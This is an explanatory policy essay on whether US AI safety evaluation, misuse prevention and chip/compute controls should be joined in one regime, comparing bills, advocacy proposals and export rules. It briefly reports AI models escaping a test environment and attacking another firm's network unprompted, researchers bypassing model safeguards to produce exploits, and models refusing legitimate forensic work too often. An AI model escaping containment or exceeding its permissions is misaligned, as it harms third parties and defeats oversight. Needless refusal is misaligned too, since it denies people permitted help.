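# Whether AI safety evaluation, misuse prevention and compute accountability belong in one regime

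## The three tasks and what it means to join them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that train them, known as frontier developers, use enormous amounts of computing power. Governments that want to limit the harm such models can do have three tasks. Safety evaluation means testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies and whether its safeguards hold. Misuse prevention covers the measures that stop people from using a model to do serious harm, from the model's own refusals and checks on its users to criminal law. Compute accountability means rules on who buys, rents, holds and uses large amounts of AI computing power, and on reporting it.

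A regime is a set of rules, the authority that applies them and the sanctions that back them. A government could put all three tasks under one regime, give each its own, or combine two and keep the third separate. The United States faces this choice now. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals in Congress by early December 2026 would each have put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were meanwhile trying to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill.

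### What each task acts on

The three tasks differ most plainly in what they deal with. An evaluator examines how a model behaves. A prosecutor or a developer's abuse team deals with what a user does. An export official tracks chips, rented server time and files of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. These differences largely determine whom the law addresses, when a rule applies and what legal basis it usually has.

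| Task | Object | Party regulated | When the rule bites | Usual legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | A model's behaviour | The developer | Before release, and again after a major change | An AI statute, or a voluntary agreement with government |
| Misuse prevention | A user's conduct | The user, and the developer who gives access | At each use, and after harm | Criminal law, with safeguard duties in some AI statutes |
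| Compute accountability | A chip, a computing service or a file of weights | The chip seller, the cloud provider, the holder of the weights | At sale, export, rental or transfer | Export control and know-your-customer rules |

Evaluation takes place before a model is deployed and may be repeated later. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December, would have required developers to run a government-designed evaluation before deploying a model. The reviewing office would then have had 90 days to finish any review it chose to open. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new fine-tuning feature or the release of a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", which calls for a new risk assessment.

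Criminal law applies after somebody has done something. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise AI-assisted computer fraud, unauthorised access and wire fraud, all offences under existing statutes (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer's safeguards work earlier, on each request a user makes.

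Compute rules have traditionally applied to shipments, but the American ones can now also apply after delivery. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an interim rule of November 2026 can require a new authorisation for chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator starts to supply a large amount of their capacity to a company with a Chinese parent.

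The field can be divided in other ways. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that AI governance needs, sorts that research by data, compute, models and deployment. Models and deployment correspond roughly to evaluation and misuse prevention, but training data has no task of its own among the three. *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024), a catalogue of governance practices, arranges them by stage in the life of an AI system, though it notes that many are relevant at several stages.

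The same caveat applies here, most of all to model weights. An export official can treat the file as an item, like a chip, while the developer's security engineers have to guard it as a secret. If the developer publishes the file, the model becomes open-weight, meaning that anybody may download it. Because publishing is a decision about release, it concerns evaluators too.

### Where the tasks touch

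Tests reveal what could be misused, and some tests make no sense without assumptions about who would misuse it. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 uses the term "baseline risk" for how far a person could get towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to a covered model. The evaluation would measure what the model adds to that, so an evaluator would be measuring what a user can do as much as how the model behaves. Government reviewers would then judge misuse prevention directly, by deciding whether the developer's safeguards were sufficient.

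The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse by people and dangerous behavior by the model itself. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute by giving a user help with a weapon that is not publicly available. Even if no user meant harm, it could also carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control.

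That second possibility has already occurred. In a letter to the administration, five U.S. senators (2026) recount that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another company's network, without any instruction to do so. Rules against misuse could not have caught anyone, because nobody had misused the models. Safeguards against misuse did hinder the victim, however. According to the senators, the company had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because an American one refused too often to be of much use.

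Computing records help in the other direction, by showing an authority which models it ought to test. Frontier training occupies a great many chips for weeks, so the owner of the chips will almost certainly notice it. The 2024 bill would have required reports from data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a site would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which the bill's duties on models began. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical capacity, so they would take longer. An authority could use a register of these sites to see where a covered model could come from. The register would not show what the operator had trained there or whether the result was dangerous, so somebody would still have to test the model.

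Once a model's weights are stolen, safeguards that depend on the developer no longer work. Usage monitoring, identity checks and account bans all operate on the developer's own servers, but a thief who has the weights can run the model elsewhere and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. A good evaluation result for the developer's product therefore does not cover the version the thief uses. The remaining constraint is hardware, since running a frontier model at scale takes many chips, and this makes compute accountability relevant to theft. The FRONTIER Act seems to treat theft in much this way, since its list of "critical safety incidents" puts unauthorised access to weights alongside loss of control of the model.

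In June 2026 the US government used export controls to respond to a misuse problem. Researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which let them use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls in full on June 30.

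LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that American export controls had until then focused on the chips and tools behind AI, not on foreign access to AI itself. Export law was a poor fit because it sorts people by nationality, and a hole in a safeguard is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one abroad. In the department's defence, it based the order partly on the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and nationality is at least relevant to that risk. It also had few other instruments available.

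### Four senses of "one regime"

People who argue for or against one regime can mean one statute, one trigger for coverage, one agency, or one power to sanction. A proposal can join the tasks in some of these senses but not others. The Romney bill, for example, joins them more fully than most proposals do, but still not in every sense.

It is certainly one statute, since a single text covers model evaluation, reports from data centres, and know-your-customer rules, which require chip sellers and cloud providers to identify their buyers and report suspicious ones. Whether Congress can pass such a broad text depends partly on how it divides subjects among its committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, into eleven bills because a single bill would have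 gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte said in September that the bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

The Romney bill has several triggers, meaning facts that bring somebody within the law. Its duties on models start at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation. It covers data centres based on their capacity, and chip sellers based on the export classification of what they sell, with identity checks only for foreign customers. A cloud company could easily fall under only one part of the bill.

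The proposal comes close to putting the work under a single agency. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design the evaluations, review the results and write the know-your-customer standards. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on the standards for guarding model weights. The Office would also have to coordinate with eight named agencies, each of which would lend it at least one employee for a year or more.

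The power to sanction covers less than the statute does. The head of the Office could prohibit the deployment of a model whose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks the developer had not sufficiently mitigated. That power does not apply to a chip seller who fails to check a buyer, because the seller deploys no model, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere in the law.

The three proposals of December 2026 combine these senses of joining differently. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each give one Commerce regulator an evaluation regime and the government the power to block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The other two rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the government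 to judge whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. The main chip proposals, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, are separate bills.

### Who holds each task in the United States

In late 2026 no American agency handles all three tasks, and none handles any one of them alone. The evaluation framework is voluntary. Under the June executive order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design the terms on which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, home of the government's model-testing office CAISI, is only consulted, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, as the National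 Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. Misuse is handled first by developers' own safeguards and then by the Justice Department under ordinary criminal law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, is responsible for compute accountability, but other agencies are involved there too. BIS described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

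Six companies also made promises in a one-page White House accord signed in September, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. A coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, must give the president recommendations within 120 days of its creation on October 4, which means by the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

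No agency formally licenses models, and the June order expressly disclaims any authority to do so. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's actions nonetheless amount to a licensing system. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26 after talks with the administration, though no statute required it to. It is also unclear who the regulator is. In August the five U.S. senators wrote to six administration officials to ask which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk, which of them decide on its release, and under what legal authority.

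### Three positions and a test case

Supporters of one regime argue that one law and one authority should cover models, users and computing power, because each task depends on information that the others produce. Supporters of separate regimes would leave each task with the body that already has the skills and legal powers for it. Supporters of the developer-centred design want one set of duties for frontier developers, covering evaluation, safeguards and the security of weights, and would leave chip and cloud controls to other authorities.

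An invented case makes the three tasks easier to compare. A foreign-owned developer rents chips from an American cloud provider and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has $200 million in revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years. After it releases the model, the safeguards against cyber misuse prove weak, and then somebody copies the weights.

The training run is three times the threshold of 10^26 operations in both the Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act. A BIS rule of January 2025, since rescinded, used the same threshold for export controls on closed model weights (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The model is therefore large enough for all three. The company is mid-sized. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over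 three years. A "very large" developer, the kind that independent verification organisations would assess, has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The rental matters because BIS had long advised that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the customer. The case leaves the owner's country unspecified because American chip rules treat a company with a Chinese parent quite differently from one with a Norwegian parent.

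Each of the three designs must specify who learns of the training run and whether they learn before or after it ends. It must also specify who tests the model before release and whether the tester, or anyone else, can block that release. Once the safeguards fail, some authority must be able to order the developer to repair them, or to withdraw the model while it does so. The copied weights are the hardest part, because by the time anyone reports the theft, the file is on a stranger's machines, and the authority that receives the report may have no power over either.

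## The case for one regime

Supporters of one regime argue mainly that it would give evaluators easier access to information. Evaluators can use computing records to identify which models to test, so an office that keeps the register of large data centres and also tests models could approach a developer halfway through a training run. If an export control agency keeps the register, the evaluators have to ask for it, and confidentiality rules may stop the agency from sharing it.

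Test results in turn matter for security, because guarding model weights against a capable thief is expensive and how much protection they need depends on what the thief could do with them. A rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required developers to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, partly so that the government could ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. A regulator in charge of both testing and security could raise the security requirement for a model as soon as a test showed, for example, that it was good at designing pathogens.

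Control of chips also gives a regulator leverage, because a developer abroad can ignore a fine but cannot train a frontier model without a great deal of hardware. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, would require every large data centre to hold a licence from the same agency that licenses training runs. If the agency refused to license a run, it could then enforce that refusal against the data centre's operator as well as the developer.

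Governments also have few people who can judge these matters, and one office would need only one team. Drafters have clearly worried about recruitment; Romney's U.S. Senate bill, for example, would let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay. This argument is weaker than the others because it depends on more overlap in skills than there is. An investigator who traces smuggled chips through shell companies would be little help in testing a model's knowledge of toxins.

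The arguments also support different degrees of merger. Separate agencies could get the information they need by sharing files, if the law required them to. Using computing power as leverage requires more than shared files, because whoever decides that a developer has broken the rules must also be able to cut off its computing power or make another agency do it.

### The Romney bill step by step

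The Romney bill, S. 5616, lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after it was introduced. Its text is still the most useful to follow because it sets out each stage from the data centre to the penalty.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The President would appoint its head, an Under Secretary with experience in national security, and the Senate would have to confirm the choice. The staff, some of them on loan from other agencies, would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill authorises $50 million for all of this.

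The Office would receive little information about computing power. The owner of a covered data centre has to report only where the facility is and who owns it, not how many chips it holds or who rents them. Know-your-customer standards fill part of this gap, but only for foreign customers. They require the chip seller or cloud provider to record the customer's name, internet address, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and where the customer will use the product.

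Developers have duties during training as well as before release. They must follow the Office's standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing risk, which can cover how they select and process training data. They must also follow security standards for model weights, and report to the Office on both.

Before release, the developer submits a written notice with the results of the Office's evaluation. If the Office chooses to open a review, the 90 days start when it accepts the notice. In that time it has to score the results against standard rubrics and decide whether the developer has reduced the risks enough. It can demand any further material it needs. An early outline of the June 2026 executive order also provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), before the administration settled on a voluntary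 30 days.

If the Under Secretary prohibits deployment, the developer must be told within five days of the end of the review and must be given an explanation. It can then submit new material and ask for a second review, which takes priority over other work and is again limited to 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Only a developer facing a prohibition has these rights, and the bill gives nobody a way to challenge a decision to allow deployment.

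Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other breaches, the bill provides a fine of up to $1 million a day. This fine is the only penalty that covers both the compute rules and the model rules. It applies to developers, chip sellers who skip the customer checks, and data-centre owners who fail to report. The Attorney General can also go to court to enforce any part of the act.

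Even so, the bill divides the work. It deals with misuse only through the developer's safeguards and leaves people who misuse a model to ordinary criminal law. CISA, not the Office, leads on security standards for model weights, though the Office receives the developers' reports and may get powers to verify them. This division is strange if test results are supposed to determine how well a developer guards its weights. The body that knows how dangerous a model is would not set the level of protection, and the bill does not tie CISA's standards to the evaluation results.

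The bill also confines mandatory tests to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Office could require a test of whether a model can break into a network, but not a general test of whether it deceives its developers or resists their control. Every two years the Office would have to study unforeseen risks, which could include deception and resistance to control, but it could only report its findings to Congress.

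### The test case under the Romney bill

In the test case, a foreign-owned developer rents chips from an American cloud provider. If the data centre is large enough, its owner has already reported it to the Office, without naming the tenant. The provider's duty to check the developer depends on where the developer is incorporated. The bill treats any company organised under American law as a U.S. person, so a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group could rent the chips without a check. A company incorporated and operating in Norway would have to give its details.

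The bill leaves it unclear whether the developer's own reports would reach the Office during training. It covers only models that users in the United States can access, and a model in training usually has no outside users. A developer could argue that its duties begin only when it is about to release the model, or even later. A court might well reject that argument because it defeats the bill's purpose, but until one did, the Office could not count on receiving these reports before training ended.

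The model is over the bill's threshold, so the developer runs the evaluation and sends its notice, regardless of its modest revenue. The bill doesn't expressly stop it from releasing the model while the Office is reviewing the results. The prohibition comes only at the end of a review, so a developer might deploy a day after giving notice. The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap, because the bill allows regulations on the timing of developers' duties.

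The Office has much less power once the model is out and its cyber safeguards prove weak. Its power to prohibit deployment comes from a review, which starts with a notice from somebody seeking to deploy. If the Office has already cleared the model, or never opened a review, it has no express power to order a repair or a withdrawal. It might not even hear of the problem, because the bill doesn't require anyone to report incidents. The Office could fine the developer if the weakness came from a breach of the red-teaming standards, but a developer can follow every standard and still release a model with weak safeguards.

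If somebody then copied the weights, a developer that had neglected CISA's standards would face the daily fine. The thief might face it too, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, and a thief who retrained the model and offered it to others would need to have it evaluated. A fine is unlikely to deter a thief whom nobody can identify. The customer checks are more promising, because a foreign thief who wanted to run the model on rented American chips would have to give a name and an owner. But the bill gives the Office no express power to make the provider turn such a customer away, so it puts the records in one regime while making almost no use of the leverage that one regime could provide.

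### Licensing designs

Two advocacy groups have drafted regimes with much stronger powers over computing. ControlAI would require a training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Romney threshold. Applicants would have to present a risk management plan, including shutdown procedures. Data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10^17 operations per second, roughly that of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare its purpose and sector.

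ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size. These include escaping the environment a model is meant to run in, improving other AI systems, and exceeding human intelligence in general tasks. A second version of the proposal, written for any country, is more explicit about sanctions. It would let the regulator withdraw licences, delete the offending systems and pursue developers under criminal law.

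The argument about scarce experts counts against the design's application licence, because few organisations train frontier models but a great many build products on them. ControlAI would reduce the load by automatically approving applications substantially similar to ones already licensed, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as similar.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, published a model bill in April 2024. The group's *Release* (2024) describes a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with emergency powers and authority over permits, hardware monitoring and liability. According to the blogger Zvi's section-by-section reading in *RTFB*, the bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern, initially using training compute to define the lower tiers. The developer of a "medium-concern" system must register its training plan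 in advance, including the location and any cloud service it will use. It must then test the system every month, and must stop training and report if the system scores 80 percent or more on any of certain benchmarks.

At that point the system becomes "high-concern", and the developer needs separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. This is probably the most literal version of the argument for joining the tasks, because the authority knows about the training run from the start and a test result during training changes what the developer may do with its chips and weights.

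| Stage | Romney bill | ControlAI | Center for AI Policy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large data centre | Report of location and owner | Compute licence | Hardware permit for high-concern systems |
| Training | Testing and security standards, no permission | Training licence | Registered plan, or a permit for high-concern systems |
| Holding the weights | CISA's security standards | The regulator's security standards | Permit for each set of weights |
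| Release | Evaluation, notice and possible review | Application licence for each product | Deployment permit |
| Danger after release | No express power to withdraw the model | A board can order a shutdown | Emergency powers over permits, weights and hardware |

Both licensing designs handle the end of the test case better than the Romney bill does. ControlAI's board could order the developer to shut the model down when the safeguards failed. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize weights and limit access to hardware. The government couldn't use either power to find a copy of the weights on an unknown machine abroad, but limiting access to hardware might make it harder for the thief to use the copy at scale.

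A single regime would give officials a great deal of discretion. Zvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, objects that the agency would score applications partly on the applicant's reputation. He fears that officials could use this to refuse a permit to Elon Musk, or to keep newcomers out. Joining the tasks strengthens that worry, because a company that fell out with the agency over one permit would still need its goodwill for the other three. He also reports that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning that the government would decide in advance what people may publish. Duffield's objection is to licensing itself, so it would apply equally if four agencies issued the four permits.

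A year later the group announced a narrower version of its proposal, which exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A federal office would still decide on deployment permits, but independent auditors would first have to certify a system's safeguards, which moves much of the testing to private firms. The proposal also sets minimum standards for security and customer checks at AI data centres. The developer in the test case has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, and whether this version would apply to it depends on how much of that went on training.

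### Executive Order 14110

The United States came closest to trying a joint regime under an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order addressed a wider set of dangers than the Romney bill (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks, and those that could evade human control through deception.

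The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The Federal Register notice of the BIS proposal lists the required information as current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, the results of red-team tests, and other information bearing on safety or national security. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. One department would therefore have received information about the training run, the test results, the security of the weights and the hardware.

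A separate part of the order imposed new record-keeping and reporting requirements about foreign users and resellers of American cloud infrastructure, as President Biden explained in a message to Congress (U.S. *House Document 118-75*). The requirements also covered foreigners who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. Their legal basis was a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The reports from developers and cluster owners were instead based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about the industries on which national defence depends.

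That statute was an awkward fit. To justify asking for safety tests, BIS had to argue that defence manufacturers would build these models into their products and needed them to be reliable. The argument is reasonable, but the provision BIS relied on only lets it obtain information, and the proposal would have given it no authority to stop a training run or a release.

BIS carried out part of the order. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed making this reporting quarterly. A company would notify BIS if it had under way, or planned within the next six months, any training run above 10^26 operations or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have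 to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

Under this scheme the government could have learned of a large training run up to six months before it began, much earlier than under the Romney bill. The reporting duty applied to U.S. persons, including companies organised in the United States. In the test case, if a developer's American subsidiary conducted the training, the developer would have had to report through it. For a developer entirely abroad, the government would have depended on the cloud provider's records about foreign customers. The order at least had a rule for each situation, though the two rules had different legal bases.

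The burden looked small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the reports would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This also ended the instruction behind both the survey and the proposed quarterly reports, as well as the order's provisions on cloud customers. The Defense Production Act did not change. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's.

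The episode is weak evidence for one regime. It suggests that a single agency can ask the same few companies about models and chips at modest cost. Nobody outside government can say how useful the answers were, since the law generally keeps them confidential. Because BIS could not block anything, the order did not test whether control of computing gives a regulator leverage over developers.

### One point of failure

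Critics object that a single office is a single point of failure. If its leaders are careless, short of money or too close to the companies, then testing, weight security and chip controls all suffer at once. Neither ControlAI nor the Romney bill addresses this objection directly, but the way each would set up the office is an indirect reply.

ControlAI would put a panel of commissioners in charge of the agency, with staggered terms and a near-even balance between the parties, so that no single appointment could change its course. Fees from the companies it licenses would fund the agency, which would protect it from budget cuts but also make it dependent on those companies. ControlAI prefers an agency outside the Commerce Department, though it accepts that Congress might leave it there, move it to another department or create a coordinating body instead. It advises against housing the agency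 in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill spreads decisions within the agency. Zvi describes panels of three randomly chosen officials who would decide on permits within 60 days, with appeals going to a board and then the courts. He also quotes a reader of the bill, Jules Robins, who welcomed a provision that gives a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head for not being cautious enough. Robins still thought the scheme relied heavily on top officials who believed in its purpose.

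Zvi complains that the appeals favor the wrong side. A company that loses can appeal repeatedly, although the bill exists to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The Romney bill has the same fault, since only a developer can appeal. Such safeguards protect companies from a harsh regulator far better than they protect the public from a lax one. A commission with members from both parties is somewhat better, because a minority member can object publicly when the majority approves a model without enough scrutiny.

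Supporters could also reply that separate offices provide a backup only when one can do the job after another has failed, which is often not possible when the job is finding models. If the chip agency misses a training run, an independent testing office may never hear of the model, so separation adds a place where things can go wrong. Theft is a harder case for supporters, because chip controls are the fallback when weight security fails, and a single incompetent office could fail at both.

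Executive Order 14110 shows a different weakness. The order called for a coordinated approach across the whole government rather than placing the work in one office, and its reporting rules had more than one legal basis. A new president still ended it with one signature because it had no statute of its own. The Center for AI Policy foresaw this problem. In October 2024 it supported the BIS reporting rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, according to its *Model Legislation* (2024) page. Under such a law, a new president could have neglected the reports but would have needed Congress to repeal the authority for them.

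## The case for separate regimes

Supporters of separate regimes argue that the three tasks deal with different things. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and each chip is a physical object with a buyer and an address, so officials can count and trace it. Model weights are a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Misuse is something a person does, often in circumstances that a tester could not have foreseen before release. Supporters conclude that one law can't fit all three tasks, and that one staff can't handle them either, because customs investigators, machine-learning engineers and detectives share few skills.

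The three tasks also require different degrees of secrecy. Chip sales are commercially confidential, though Congress has good reason to see the totals. Some tests of weapons-related abilities have to be classified, while criminal trials take place in public. A single office would have to treat all its work as secretly as its most sensitive tests, or else restrict what its teams share with each other. Those restrictions would end much of the free flow of information that makes one regime attractive.

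### Defences downstream of the model

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for treating misuse separately. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The criminal can ask a model for a persuasive email, just as a marketing department might. The harm comes from the link and the sender's purpose, and the model may have no information about either. A developer could train its model to refuse anything ambiguous, but it would then turn away honest users too, as happened to the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July 2026.

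Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Against phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings and staff training. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extend this conclusion to policy in general. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks than restrict who can have powerful models, partly because such restrictions fail once somebody leaks or publishes one capable model.

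If AI misuse is best stopped by defending its targets, most misuse prevention belongs to the bodies that already deal with those targets, such as bank supervisors and cybersecurity agencies. A model regulator would have no authority over an email provider and little knowledge of spam filtering.

Phishing is a favourable example, however, because attempts are frequent and each does limited damage, so defenders see enough failures to improve their filters. With pathogens, one of the few downstream checks is at the companies that make DNA to order, and a single missed order could be catastrophic. Cyberattacks fall somewhere between. Software owners can fix a flaw once they learn of it, but a model could find hundreds of flaws far faster than people can fix them.

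Defenders need warning, and testing the model before release is the most reliable way to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and would keep red-teaming, largely to tell defenders what to prepare for. Their argument therefore supports taking much of misuse prevention away from a model regulator, but it gives no reason to separate evaluators from the people who need the results, and it does not directly apply to chips.

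### Rules on use

A related American argument is that the law should regulate the deployment of AI models rather than their release. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, draws this distinction in *What Policymakers Need to Know About AI* (2024). Weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them or builds them into a product, and he would attach legal duties to that later step. A hospital that used a model to choose treatments would be responsible for the treatments, and someone who used one to break into computer networks would be liable under computer crime law, but the researcher who posted the weights would not be liable in either case.

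Supporters of separate regimes also make a constitutional argument. The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication, and some courts have applied it to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. If model weights are speech in the same way, a licensing requirement for publishing them is hard to defend, whereas a law against computer fraud avoids this problem because it punishes conduct.

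It is far from certain that courts would treat weights like source code. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but even specialists understand only a little of what the billions of numbers in a weight file do. In 2001, an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order concerned what the program did rather than what it expressed. The free-speech argument is also mainly about publication, so it helps a company much less if it keeps its weights private and sells access to the model.

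The argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but rules on use are also hardest to enforce for these models. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no logs with the developer, and the police will probably hear of a crime only after the harm is done.

Constitutional risk is one reason to separate the statutes. A court might strike down a licensing requirement for publishing model weights on free-speech grounds, but a separate chip law would survive because chips are clearly not speech. The advantage is small, since a court can usually strike down one part of a statute and leave the rest in force.

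### The H200 decision

Compute accountability already has a largely separate regime. BIS licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its record in 2025 and 2026 is the best available evidence of how a separate regime performs.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues say the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* calls the decision a marked break with the policy of both the Biden administration and Trump's first administration. The plan included a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

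Media reports attributed the decision partly to claimed advances by Huawei, the Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, replied that Huawei had illegally obtained the chip behind those claims through shell companies and that its next product would probably be worse. He took this as a sign that the old controls were working.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lesser power. An exporter had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their chips, and that China and Macau would receive no more than half as many units as customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory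 had to check each shipment, though it could test just a sample. The buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and the exporter had to list remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia.

The rule took effect on the day of publication without a public comment period, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement. A Chinese company's data centre in China now qualified for case-by-case review, but the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. This difference makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power out of the Chinese government's reach.

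On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for AI chip sales to China. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, in The Straits Times, reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips between December and May and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. The department approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and by November all four were on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

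The timing makes this look a little less bad. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, the Pentagon briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew the listing and restored it only in June, after the approvals. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. BIS did hold back most of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted.

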